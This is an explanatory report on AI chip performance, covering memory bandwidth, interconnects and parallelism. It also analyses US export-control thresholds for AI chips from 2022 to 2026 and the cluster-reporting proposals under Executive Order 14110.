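| Operations per byte | H100 | H20 | Faster chip |
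|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.35 | 4 | H20, by 19% |
| 20 | 67 | 80 | H20, by 19% |
| 44 | 147 | 148 | about equal |
| 100 | 335 | 148 | H100, 2.3 times |
| 300 or more | 989 | 148 | H100, 6.7 times |

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the chip does about two operations with each parameter, a multiplication and an addition. A 16-bit parameter is two bytes, so the chip does about one operation per byte if it uses each parameter it reads from memory for only one token, or 100 if it uses it for 100 tokens. The number of operations per byte is therefore roughly the number of tokens the chip processes together. With 8-bit numbers, the operations per byte double, but so does the chip's peak speed, so it still takes about 300 tokens to keep an H100 busy.

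In training, a chip typically works on thousands of tokens at a time, which is far to the right of the bend for both chips. At that number of tokens, the H20 takes 6.7 times as long as the H100.

When a model writes an answer, it has to finish each token before it can start the next. For a single user, the chip reads all the parameters to produce each token, and the H20 is slightly faster at this. Serving many users together raises the number of operations per byte read, but the chip also has to store intermediate results for each conversation and read them for that user alone. These results take up memory, which limits how many users the chip can serve at once.

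The H20's advantage doesn't extend to reading the user's prompt. All of the prompt's tokens are available from the start, so the chip can process them together. Spheron's *The Roofline Model for LLM Inference* gives the example of a 2,048-token prompt, which allows about 2,048 operations per byte, seven times what the H100 needs to reach its peak.

Which of the two chips is faster depends on the request. The estimates here assume a single user, a 500-token answer and a model with 70 billion parameters stored in 8 bits each, and they count only the time spent reading the parameters and multiplying by them. With a prompt of 2,048 tokens, the H20 needs about 9.7 seconds and the H100 about 10.6. With a prompt of 30,000 tokens, the H20 needs 23 seconds and the H100 less than 13. The H20 is usually described as an inference chip, which is accurate for short questions with long answers but much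 less so for a service that reads long documents.

TPP measures none of this. The H20 generates an answer for a single user faster than the H100 does, yet its TPP is 2,368, compared with 15,832 for the H100.

### Combining corrections across many chips

When chips train copies of a model on different batches of text, each chip computes a gradient, which is a list of corrections with one number per parameter. The chips have to combine their gradients at every step. They do this with an all-reduce, which adds up the lists and gives every chip the total.

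With 70 billion parameters at two bytes each, the gradient takes up 140 gigabytes. If 1,024 chips sent theirs to a single chip over a 400-gigabit connection, that chip would spend 48 minutes receiving them. A ring avoids this bottleneck by sharing the work equally. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying NCCL*, describe how Nvidia's communication software does it. With four chips, the steps are:

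1. Each chip cuts its gradient into four quarters and sends one of them to the next chip in the ring, a different quarter for each chip.
2. Each chip adds the quarter it receives to its own copy of that quarter and passes the sum on. After three transfers, each chip holds the finished total for one quarter.
3. The chips pass the finished quarters around the ring. After three more transfers, every chip has all four.

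Each chip has sent six quarters, or 1.5 times the size of the gradient. With N chips, each sends a piece of 1/N of the gradient 2(N−1) times, as *Optimizing Network Performance for Distributed DNN Training on GPU Clusters* (2019) also puts it, so the amount each chip sends is

2(N−1)/N × the size of the gradient

This comes to 245 gigabytes for 8 chips and 280 for 1,024. It never exceeds twice the size of the gradient, however many chips take part. Dividing by the bandwidth in one direction gives the time:

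| Connection | Gigabytes per second, each way | 8 chips | 1,024 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network at 100 Gbit/s | 12.5 | 19.6 seconds | 22.4 seconds |
| Network at 400 Gbit/s | 50 | 4.9 seconds | 5.6 seconds |
| NVLink, H100 | 450 | 0.54 seconds | – |
| NVLink, Rubin | 1,500 | 0.16 seconds | – |

The last column is empty for NVLink because it doesn't connect that many chips.

These times are somewhat artificial, because a 140-gigabyte model doesn't fit in an H100's 80 gigabytes of memory. If each group of eight chips shares one copy of the model instead, each chip handles an eighth of the gradient. The exchange among 1,024 chips then takes about 0.7 seconds at 400 gigabits per second and 2.8 seconds at 100.

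Whether the exchange slows down training depends on how long the chips calculate between exchanges. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so if the chips process 4 million tokens per step at 40% of peak speed, the calculation takes a little over 4 seconds. They produce the gradient during the last two thirds of that time, about 2.8 seconds, and can send the finished parts while they work on the rest. The exchange fits easily into those 2.8 seconds at 400 gigabits per second, but only just fits at 100.

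With ten times as many chips on the same 4 million tokens, the calculation takes 0.4 seconds, but the exchange takes as long as before. Even at 400 gigabits per second, the chips would spend much of their time waiting. The developer could give them more text per step, but beyond some point larger steps need more text to improve the model by the same amount. Slow links therefore limit how many chips can usefully work on one training run, which is why some proposals would cap bandwidth to prevent large-scale training.

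### What latency adds

Each transfer also has a fixed delay, however little data it carries. Hu and colleagues list three methods that Nvidia's software can choose from:

| Method | Delay per transfer | Share of peak bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | about 6 microseconds | nearly all |
| LL128 | about 2 microseconds | about 95% |
| LL | about 1 microsecond | 25–50% |

The LL method attaches a 4-byte marker to every 4 bytes of data so that the receiver can use the data at once instead of waiting for a large block to arrive. Half of the bytes it sends are therefore markers. LL128 uses an 8-byte marker for every 120 bytes of data, but works only on hardware that can write 128 bytes in one indivisible step.

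Latency hardly matters when chips exchange large gradients. A ring of 1,024 chips makes 2,046 consecutive transfers, and a latency of 6 microseconds per transfer adds 12 milliseconds to an exchange that takes seconds.

The delay per transfer matters when eight H100s write an answer together. If they share a 70-billion-parameter model at 8 bits, each needs 2.6 milliseconds per token to read its part of the parameters. A model of this size has about 80 layers, and the chips have to combine their results twice in each, which makes 160 exchanges per token. If the chips are connected in a ring, each exchange takes 14 transfers in sequence. With a delay of 1 microsecond per transfer, the exchanges take 2.2 milliseconds, nearly as long as reading the parameters. Each exchange carries only about 16 kilobytes, so doubling NVLink's bandwidth would save almost no time. Software can shorten the delay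 by using a tree instead of a ring, or by having the switches add up the results.

### Which links each kind of split needs

Developers can divide the work of training in several ways and usually combine them.

| Split | What the chips exchange | How often | Links needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| By text (data parallelism) | gradients | once per step | network |
| By layer (pipeline parallelism) | results at the boundary between two groups of layers | once per portion of text | network |
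| Within each matrix (tensor parallelism) | partial results | several times per layer | NVLink |
| By expert (expert parallelism) | tokens and their results | twice per layer with experts | preferably NVLink |

*AI / ML Infrastructure* sums up the first three as putting the "chattiest traffic on the fastest tier". In an example from *GPUs for LLMs*, a developer has 4,096 H100s in servers of eight. The eight chips in a server split each matrix. Eight servers in a row hold successive groups of layers, and 64 of these rows work on different text.

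The roofline model explains why the split within matrices has to stay inside the server. Austin and colleagues work out a case in which two chips each multiply half of two matrices and then swap their partial sums. The chips do enough arithmetic to cover the swap only if the dimension they split is larger than

2 × (peak speed ÷ link bandwidth in one direction)

This limit is about 4,400 for two H100s connected by NVLink and nearly 40,000 for two connected by a 400-gigabit network. The matrices in large language models have dimensions above 8,000, so the split works over NVLink, but over the network the chips would be idle most of the time. The limit rises with more than two chips, because each chip does less arithmetic per byte exchanged.

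Distance makes the difference larger. Light takes about 5 milliseconds to travel through 1,000 kilometers of fiber. In a ring that spans two sites this far apart, each piece of the gradient crosses the gap at most four times, which adds up to 20 milliseconds. If chips split the matrices of an 80-layer model between the sites, they would wait for about 320 exchanges per portion of text, which would take at least 1.6 seconds. Developers who train across distant sites therefore keep such splits within a site.

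The fourth kind of split matters mainly for "mixture-of-experts" models, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel blocks, or experts. The chips have to send every token to whichever chips hold its experts and then collect the results. DeepSeek's R1 chooses among 256 experts per layer. If more than eight B200s in ordinary servers share them, the traffic leaves NVLink and bandwidth drops by a factor of 18, according to SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B*. In the 72-chip rack, the traffic can stay on NVLink. At 125 tokens per second per user, SemiAnalysis found that the rack produced up to 4.4 times as many tokens per chip as the B200 servers, although its chips are only about 11% faster on paper.

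### What US rules count as bandwidth

In its 2022 export rule, BIS measured a chip's "aggregate bidirectional transfer rate over all inputs and outputs", and counted only data going "to or from integrated circuits other than volatile memories". Volatile memory loses its contents without power, and includes the memory chips next to an AI processor. The definition adds up both directions and all of a chip's links, which settles two of the ambiguities in quoted figures. The H100's total is about 1,026 gigabytes per second, with 900 from NVLink and about 126 from PCIe. As with speed, BIS assumed the highest value in the manufacturer's manual or brochure.

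The definition did not count memory bandwidth, which mainly determines how fast a chip generates answers. BIS removed this text in 2023 when it introduced TPP.

In January 2026 BIS defined two quantities that exporters must declare for certain chips bound for China. "Interconnect bandwidth" is "the aggregate bidirectional transfer rate over all of the IC's inputs and outputs" (IC means integrated circuit). It includes PCIe but excludes "bandwidth to other ICs on the same package". "Total DRAM bandwidth" is "the aggregate memory bandwidth in gigabytes per second between the IC" and its DRAM chips (the standard type of working memory), whether or not they share its package. The H200 has an interconnect bandwidth of about 1,026 gigabytes per second and a total DRAM bandwidth of 4,800.

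Excluding links within a package makes sense for the connection between a processor and its memory, which the second quantity covers. The exclusion also omits the 10 terabytes per second between the two processor dies of a Blackwell chip, so a designer can join more dies in one package without raising the declared figure. The wording is less clear for a chip whose NVLink-style circuits sit on a separate die, because a literal reader could argue that the processor die then has no outside connections to declare. BIS presumably means the package as a whole, but it doesn't state this in its notes.

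If a chip reaches some of its memory through an interconnect, an exporter may count that bandwidth as interconnect bandwidth under the BIS notes. Any of it not counted there must count as DRAM bandwidth, so none can be left out of both. The choice matters because the January rule sets a numerical limit for DRAM bandwidth and none for interconnect bandwidth. For example, a B300 in a 72-chip rack can reach the memory of a neighboring conventional processor over a link of 900 gigabytes per second, which an exporter could count as interconnect.

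Both definitions exclude memory on the processor die. This memory is usually SRAM, which is faster than DRAM but takes up much more space per bit. Groq built its first AI chip to hold parameters entirely in SRAM and spread each model over hundreds of chips. That chip has a total DRAM bandwidth of zero, although Groq designed it to generate answers quickly.

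## Speed and bandwidth limits in chip export rules

Since October 2022, BIS has based its limits for AI chips on changing combinations of computing speed, bandwidth between chips, speed per square millimeter and memory bandwidth. Nvidia responded to most of the changes with a new chip for China that fell just below the limits. The table shows how the first two versions of the rule apply to five Nvidia chips. Bandwidth is the total for both directions, in gigabytes per second.

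| | A100 | A800 | H100 | H800 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 4,992 | 4,992 | 15,832 | 15,832 | 2,368 |
| Performance density | 6.0 | 6.0 | 19.4 | 19.4 | 2.9 |
| Bandwidth to other chips | 663 | 463 | 1,026 | 526 | 1,026 |
| Over the 2022 limits? | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| Over the 2023 limits? | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |

### October 2022: fast chips with fast links

Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a license for China only if it scored at least 4,800 in bits × TOPS, the forerunner of TPP, and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips. Both limits were based on the A100, which scores 4,992 and has 600 gigabytes per second of NVLink bandwidth. In August 2022, the US government had already told Nvidia by letter that it needed a license for the A100, the H100 and any later chip that matched the A100 on both measures.

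The bandwidth condition kept gaming hardware out of the rule. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card released the same month, scores about 5,285, more than the A100, so a limit on speed alone would have covered the RTX 4090 too. But it has no NVLink and exchanges data at only about 63 gigabytes per second over PCIe.

A manufacturer could avoid the limits by lowering either chip speed or interconnect bandwidth. Nvidia introduced the A800 in November 2022, with NVLink cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second, and the H800 in March 2023, with NVLink cut from 900 to 400. Both kept the full 16-bit and 8-bit speed of the original chips.

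The slower links slowed Chinese developers only a little. Eight H100s need 0.54 seconds to combine the gradients of a 70-billion-parameter model over NVLink, and eight H800s would need about 1.2 seconds. Traffic between servers was not slowed, because it goes through separate network adapters. The cut mattered most when developers split matrices between chips. Two H100s can exchange data while they compute, without adding time, if the dimension they split is larger than about 4,400, but two H800s need a dimension larger than about 9,900, which is more than many large language models have.

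The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in 2024 and worked around the chip's slower links by not splitting matrices across chips during training. To do this, its engineers had to reduce memory use. Developers can often rearrange a training run to suit slower links, but no rearrangement would cut the arithmetic it needs to a seventh.

### October 2023: TPP and performance density

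The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) received 43 comments on the 2022 rule and answered them when it published the replacement. One commenter thought the rule was too complex for anyone but a small group of specialists to fully understand, and expected smaller firms either to break it unknowingly or to give up legal sales out of caution. BIS disagreed that only specialists could understand the rule, but simplified the calculation. Others asked for more time before such rules take effect. BIS replied that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers acquire key manufacturing equipment and stockpile parts for supercomputers. Under the 2022 rule's bandwidth condition, those buyers had been able to order A800s for eleven months and H800s for seven.

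In the new version, BIS dropped the bandwidth condition and sorted chips by TPP and performance density. The entry for AI chips, 3A090, has had these tiers since:

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a.1 | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b.1 | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

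A chip falls under the entry if it meets any one row. The A800 and H800 fall under a.1 regardless of their interconnect bandwidth. A chip with a density of 5.92 would reach a TPP of 4,800 at 811 square millimeters, almost exactly the size of the H100's processor. This means a.2 covers smaller chips that are as dense as a full-size chip at the 4,800 limit. If Nvidia divided the H100 into four smaller chips, each would still need a license under a.2.

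The "b" tiers cover slower chips, which BIS put under a lighter procedure. Applications to send an "a" chip for data centers to China faced a presumption of denial, meaning that BIS would refuse unless the applicant gave it a strong reason to approve. For a "b" chip, the exporter could notify BIS 25 days in advance and ship unless BIS required a license. BIS also extended the license requirement beyond China and Macau to several dozen other countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. The extension also covered companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever they operate.

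Without the bandwidth condition, BIS exempted gaming cards another way, by excluding chips that are not "designed or marketed" for data centers, provided their TPP is below 4,800. The RTX 4090 was above that, so Nvidia released a version for China, the 4090 D, with 11% fewer active cores and a TPP of about 4,700. Its performance density is about 7.7, well over the limit in a.2, but the exemption covers it as long as Nvidia sells it for desktop computers. The exemption depends partly on the seller's intentions, and a buyer can still put gaming cards in a data center.

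Nvidia also prepared three data center chips for China, each just outside a different row of the table:

- The L2 has a TPP of 1,544, below the 1,600 at which the lowest tiers begin.
- The L20 has a TPP of 1,912 and a density of 3.14, so it misses the 3.2 in b.2.
- The H20 has a TPP of 2,368 and misses b.1 by 32 points. Its density of 2.9 keeps it out of b.2.

The H20's density is so low because Nvidia used a processor as large as the H100's and disabled most of its speed. Buyers therefore pay for an expensive chip that runs at 15% of its potential speed. This presumably deters them somewhat, but the H20 still sold well. Because BIS no longer limited link bandwidth, Nvidia also gave the H20 the full 900 gigabytes per second of NVLink bandwidth, which it had reduced on the H800.

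### Where a limit on links survives

The AI chip entry no longer includes a bandwidth criterion, since the text of 3A090.a and 3A090.b contains no transfer rate. BIS says in one of its replies in the 2023 preamble that it kept the criterion, but a preamble explains a rule and doesn't change the regulation.

The bandwidth criterion remains in a lower entry, 3A991.p, which covers chips that are not controlled elsewhere and that either perform at least 8 trillion operations per second or exchange at least 150 gigabytes per second with chips other than volatile memories. The H20 exceeds both thresholds several times over. The entry has little effect on ordinary trade with China, because it mostly requires licenses for destinations such as Iran and North Korea and for military users. No published limit on interconnect bandwidth has applied to chip exports to commercial data centers in China since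 November 2023.

### Memory bandwidth: December 2024 and April 2025

TPP and performance density both measure arithmetic, so they missed the H20's main strength, its fast memory. BIS approached this gap from two sides.

BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (December 2024) targeted high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory chips that sit beside an AI processor. It added paragraph 3A090.c, which covers HBM with a "memory bandwidth density" above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter. The exporter divides the stack's bandwidth by its area, so a manufacturer can't avoid the limit by selling smaller stacks, just as performance density removed the advantage of smaller processors. A typical HBM3 stack carries 819 gigabytes per second on about 110 square millimeters, a density of roughly 7. All HBM in production at the time exceeded the limit.

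The paragraph covers HBM sold on its own, but not HBM that shares a package with a processor if the package's main function is processing. Chinese firms that design their own AI chips, such as Huawei, could therefore no longer buy stacks to put beside their processors, but Nvidia could keep selling them H20s containing 96 gigabytes of HBM. The exclusion also made it possible to obtain HBM by buying packages and removing the memory. SemiAnalysis reported in 2025 that Huawei had obtained HBM in packages with a weak, cheap processor and solder that made the stacks easy to remove.

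In April 2025, BIS restricted exports of the H20 by letter, which allows it to impose a license requirement on a single company without publishing a rule. Nvidia disclosed that it now needed a license to send China the H20 or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or combination of the two. The government said it was worried that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for H20s it could no longer sell.

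The exact limits never appeared in the regulations, but Intel passed them on to its Chinese customers, according to press reports at the time. A chip needed a license if it reached any one of these values, in gigabytes per second:

| | Limit | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth | 1,400 | 4,000 |
| Bandwidth to other chips | 1,100 | 1,026 |
| Both together | 1,700 | 5,026 |

Unlike in 2022, a chip fell under the rules if it met any one of these conditions, so weakening one part of it was not enough to avoid them. Nvidia's next product for China, the RTX 6000D, used ordinary graphics memory with a bandwidth of 1,398 gigabytes per second. That is only two gigabytes per second below the limit, which suggests that Intel's figures were right.

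The government kept the license requirement but changed course within three months on granting licenses. In July 2025 it told Nvidia that it would grant licenses for the H20, and in August it began to issue them. President Trump said that Nvidia would pay the government 15% of the revenue in return. Fortune (2025) reported in August that Nvidia had left the H20 out of its $54 billion forecast for the next quarter because of "geopolitical issues", though its finance chief thought sales of up to $5 billion were possible if those issues receded. The issues persisted, as Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the chip.

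### The January 2026 rule

In December 2025, President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, a much faster chip than the H20, in exchange for a 25% surcharge (Bloomberg, *Nvidia Wins Trump's Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China*, 2025). The research firm TechInsights put the H200 at 13 times the H20's speed by comparing 3,958 trillion operations per second with 296 (*Trump Approves H200 Exports to China*, 2025). However, it used a figure with sparsity for the H200 but not for the H20. On the same basis, the H200 is 6.7 times as fast.

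The Bureau of Industry and Security put the decision into regulation on January 15, 2026. Applications now get a case-by-case review instead of a presumption of denial if the chip has

- a TPP below 21,000, and
- a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

BIS names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips within the limits. Both limits are about a third higher than the H200's figures, which are a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000, and BIS appears to have set the TPP limit to fit that chip. Nvidia's B300 is far outside the limits, with a TPP of 60,000 and a bandwidth of 8,000.

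A chip that exceeds either limit loses the case-by-case review. The 2022 rule applied only to chips that exceeded both of that rule's limits. The newer design is harder to get around, but it leaves a gap because its two limits don't cover performance density or interconnect bandwidth. For example, the B200 has two processor dies. A version with one die and half the memory would have a TPP of 18,000 and a memory bandwidth of about 4,000 GB/s, below both limits, and a buyer could link two of them to replace most of what Nvidia had removed.

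The volume cap blocks chips made only for China. The exporter has to show that the product's exports to China and Macau will be no more than 50% of what US customers have received for use in the United States, counted from the product's launch to the date of the application. If Nvidia had delivered a million H200s to US customers for use in the United States, it could export up to 500,000 to China and Macau. A chip made only for China has no US sales, so its cap would be zero. In its summary of the rule, BIS also limits the policy to chips that were on sale in the United States when the rule came out, but it doesn't repeat this condition in the regulation itself.

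BIS compares shipments of the product in the preamble's description of the cap, but the regulation uses aggregate TPP, which is the number of chips multiplied by the TPP of each. The two measures give the same result for a single version of a chip but can differ if a product comes in several versions. Nvidia also sells an H200 for ordinary air-cooled servers, with a TPP of about 13,400. If all million US chips were of that kind and China bought only the faster version, a cap on units would allow 500,000 chips and a cap on TPP about 422,000. The TPP measure should prevail because the regulation is binding.

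#### What the exporter declares

The application must include five specifications: TPP, total DRAM bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, in-package DRAM capacity, and peak power consumption at maximum TPP. The exporter must also explain any change in them since the model first shipped. Only TPP and DRAM bandwidth have limits. The other three give BIS a fuller description of the chip and a record it could use to detect an undisclosed upgrade.

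Most of the remaining conditions concern supply and the customer:

- Exports may not delay any US customer's order for the exporter's advanced chips, or divert foundry capacity from chips for US users.
- Military and intelligence users may not get the chips or remote access to them.
- The buyer must describe how it screens its own customers and how it secures the site.
- The exporter must list any intended remote users in China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.
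- A buyer that rents out computing power may not pass on model weights trained on the chips to users whom the application doesn't name, unless BIS agrees.

BIS can check most of the technical specifications by testing a chip. It has no comparable way to check who uses the chips once they are in China, and relies mainly on what the buyer tells the exporter.

The policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. Applications to send H200s to a Chinese company's data center in Malaysia, or to ship them to China from a warehouse in a third country, still face a presumption of denial. A Chinese cloud company may therefore get a license more easily for a data center in China than for one abroad, which seems odd for a policy meant to limit China's computing power. This is probably because BIS wants every chip to pass through the United States first.

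#### The laboratory

An independent laboratory must review every shipment before it leaves the country. The laboratory must have its headquarters and do its testing in the United States, and none of its owners can be based in China or another embargoed country. It cannot have a stake in the exporter, the buyer or anyone else in the transaction, or earn anything from the export except its fee. The laboratory chooses which sample of each batch to test.

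BIS doesn't require laboratories to confirm a chip's power consumption, so they may have no reason to measure it carefully, even though it is one of the better clues to hidden speed.

The exporter chooses and pays the laboratory, which gives the laboratory a commercial reason to be lenient. BIS can partly counter this because it may disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason. The exporter then loses access to case-by-case review until it names another laboratory.

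### What has been licensed and shipped

BIS expected the new policy to bring in about 100 more license applications a year, but very few chips have been shipped. A Commerce Department official told Congress on February 24, 2026 that China had not received any H200s, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). The next day, Nvidia announced a license to export a small number, subject to inspection in the United States and a 25% duty, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Gets US License for Small Amount of H200 Exports to China* (2026). Because chips made in Taiwan have to enter the United States for the required testing, customs can collect the duty then.

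By mid-May about ten Chinese companies had licenses to buy H200s, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. None had received any chips, according to TechRepublic's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled* (2026), which attributed the delay to both Beijing's security concerns and US conditions. Deliveries had begun by July. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that they were "minimal", according to Benzinga's *Nvidia Starts H200 AI Chip Shipments to China*. On November 17 Nvidia forecast revenue of $130 billion for its next quarter, assuming none from data center computing in China, according to secwatch.observer's summary of its filing, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

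In a comment on the 2022 rule, a member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would fill the gap if American firms couldn't sell. BIS answered that it shared the concern about unilateral U.S. controls and tried to keep them narrow. In 2026, American firms could sell, at least on paper, but the Chinese government held its companies back from buying. That is consistent with Beijing wanting to give domestic chipmakers the market, but it doesn't show whether earlier controls created that preference or only strengthened it.

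Exports are close to zero, so nobody has tested the January limits at scale. The cap of 50% of US volume makes no difference at that level, and a laboratory that has examined a few small batches has had little chance to catch violations.

### The presumption on foundries

All of these limits assume that the exporter knows the chip's speed and reports it honestly. That assumption is reasonable for Nvidia, which publishes datasheets and has a lot to lose from misreporting. It is less reliable for a foundry, which makes chips to other firms' designs. The foundry receives a file with the transistor layout and may never learn what the chip is for. In late 2024, researchers who took apart a Huawei AI processor found silicon made by TSMC, which had apparently produced it for another Chinese designer.

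In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security responded by reversing the burden of proof. If a logic chip comes from a 16/14-nanometer process or a more advanced one, the foundry must presume that it falls under 3A090.a and is meant for data centers. It then needs a license for any destination where such chips require one, unless someone overcomes the presumption. The law firm ArentFox Schiff describes three ways to do this:

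1. The designer is on BIS's list of approved designers, or counts as an authorized one, and attests that the chip's TPP and performance density are below the limits of 3A090.a.
2. The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other embargoed countries, and attests that the finished chip is below the transistor limit.
3. A packaging company that BIS has approved makes the same attestation.

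The basic limit is 30 billion transistors. For chips without HBM, BIS planned to raise it to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029, because ordinary processors also gain transistors every few years.

#### How well transistors stand in for speed

The speed possible under the transistor limit depends on the type of chip. The A100 has 54 billion transistors and about 92 points of TPP per billion, so a 30-billion-transistor chip with that ratio would have a TPP of around 2,800. With the H100's ratio, its TPP would be about 5,900, and with the B300's, about 8,700.

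A designer who devoted as much of the chip to matrix multiplication as Nvidia does could therefore stay below 30 billion transistors and still exceed the TPP threshold of 4,800 in 3A090.a.1. The chip would legally need a license, because an attestation only removes the presumption and doesn't change the chip's TPP. But the foundry would have no obvious reason to suspect it. The transistor limit is better at clearing phone and laptop processors quickly than at stopping someone who designs an AI chip to stay under it.

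#### The change of November 2026

BIS closed part of this gap in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the same rule that regulates Chinese companies' remote use of foreign data centers. The rule removed the two routes based on transistor counts for some designers. According to 이 (2026) in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, a report in the South Korean newspaper Electronic Times, the change applies if the designer or its ultimate parent is based in China, Russia or another country in the US groups of concern, or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. BIS added those last five countries because it sees a higher risk there that chips will be passed on. It now also requires a license to send advanced AI chips to these five countries, with an exemption for US-owned companies.

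Broadly, BIS wants to prevent a Chinese company from setting up a design firm in Southeast Asia, dividing an AI processor into parts with fewer than 30 billion transistors each, and ordering the parts from a foundry in Taiwan or South Korea. The foundry could truthfully attest to the transistor count. Two parts with 28 billion transistors each and the H100's ratio of TPP to transistors would together have a TPP of about 11,000.

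Approved or authorized status is now the only route open to designers in the affected countries. BIS argues that this gives the government "critical oversight" of companies that use advanced manufacturing in third countries. In practice, BIS no longer uses the physical measure for these designers. It vets the company, then accepts the company's own statement of the chip's speed.

The burden falls mainly on small, legitimate design firms, which had used the transistor routes because they lacked approved status. It also falls on the companies that make and package their chips. 이 points out that six of the 24 packaging companies on BIS's approved list, including Samsung, are South Korean and could lose some of that business.

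To be approved, a chip designer must apply to a committee of US agencies. Designers based in Taiwan or in a group of allied countries have counted as authorized without applying. That automatic status was due to end on April 13, 2026, but BIS (2026) moved the date to December 31. The November rule has been in force since November 19, though companies can comment on it until January 19, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster.

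## Rules for clusters and data centers

To set a threshold for a cluster or a data center, a regulator has to decide which chips to count together. Since 2023, US rules and proposals have grouped chips by building, by network, by owner and by the customer who rents them.

### Executive Order 14110

President Biden's order of October 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defense. The order required two kinds of reports to the Commerce Department.

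The first came from developers of powerful general-purpose models. They had to report their training plans, how they protected the training from theft and sabotage, who held the finished parameters, and the results of tests in which experts tried to provoke dangerous behavior. Until the department set its own conditions, these duties applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23.

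The second came from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster, whatever they used it for. They had to report its existence, its location and its total computing power. A cluster counted if it met three conditions:

- Its machines were physically co-located in a single data center.
- Data center networking of over 100 gigabits per second connected them "transitively", meaning directly or through other machines.
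- Its theoretical maximum speed for training AI was 10^20 integer or floating-point operations per second.

Each condition was open to interpretation. The order didn't define what counted as a single data center, and large sites often consist of several buildings. An owner with three buildings of 4×10^19 operations per second each would have had to report them if the whole site counted as one data center, but not if each building counted separately.

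The network condition didn't specify whether the 100 gigabits per second applied to each cable, each chip or each server. An H100 server usually has eight network adapters, so the choice can change the measured bandwidth by a factor of eight. "Over 100" also excluded links of exactly 100 gigabits per second, a standard speed. Links of that speed are just about enough for 1,024 H100s to train a 70-billion-parameter model without waiting for each other's gradients.

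### The 2024 reporting proposal

In September 2024 BIS proposed to replace the order's temporary conditions with a regular quarterly report. A US company would have had to notify BIS if it was carrying out a training run of more than 10^26 operations or acquiring a large cluster, or planned to do either within six months. BIS would then have sent questions about security, test results and ownership of the model, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. The company would also have had to report in each of the next seven quarters, even if only to confirm that it had nothing new to report. BIS expected the proposal to affect at most 15 companies.

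BIS kept the speed threshold of 10^20 operations per second but changed the rest of the cluster definition. It raised the network bandwidth threshold from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the condition that the machines be in a single data center. It also specified that the speed is calculated without sparsity.

The higher network threshold suited newer hardware, since H100 clusters typically have 400 gigabits per second per chip and A100 clusters often had 200. However, if the threshold applied to each link, an owner could have avoided it by giving each chip two 200-gigabit links instead of one 400-gigabit link, with little loss of performance. Dropping the location condition was probably more useful, because two sites connected by fast fiber could then count as one cluster.

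President Trump revoked the executive order on January 20, 2025, before BIS had issued a final rule. The proposal never took effect, and no general duty to report large clusters replaced it.

### How many chips make 10^20 operations per second

Neither the order nor the proposal specified the bit length of an operation. The table shows how many chips are needed to reach 10^20 operations per second at each bit length, based on peak speeds without sparsity.

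| Chip | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 101,000 | 50,500 | – |
| B200 (1,000 watts) | 44,400 | 22,200 | 11,100 |
| B300 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 6,700 |

At 4 bits, 93 racks of B300s are enough. At 16 bits, the same number of operations per second takes 556 racks.

Whether speed is measured at 16 or 8 bits mattered for at least one real cluster. In September 2024, the month of the BIS proposal, Elon Musk announced that xAI had put a cluster of 100,000 H100s into operation. If that number is exact, the cluster's speed was 1% below the threshold at 16 bits and almost twice the threshold at 8 bits.

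The order counted a cluster's speed "for training AI", so a company could argue that it should use the number format it trains in. But that format changes. DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic for its V3 model with 8-bit numbers in 2024, and Nvidia researchers trained a 12-billion-parameter model mostly with 4-bit numbers in 2025. Under the company's interpretation, the same cluster could cross the threshold because its owner changed the training software.

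A threshold in total processing performance (TPP) would avoid most of this. A rate of 10^20 operations per second at 16 bits equals 1.6 billion TPP, which takes 101,000 H100s whether their TPP is calculated at 16 or 8 bits. The B300 is an exception because its TPP is higher at 4 bits.

### Identifying cloud customers

The executive order also told the Commerce Department to require US cloud providers to report when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Under the temporary test, a model qualified if its training run both took more than 10^26 operations and used a cluster that met the three conditions above.

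In January 2024 the department proposed rules for this that would have required cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers and the ultimate owners of any that were businesses. They would have had to record names, addresses, means of payment and internet addresses, and report a relevant training run within 15 days of learning about it. The department hadn't finalized the rules when Trump revoked Biden's order. The identity checks also rested on an order from Trump's first term, but the duty to report training runs came from Biden's.

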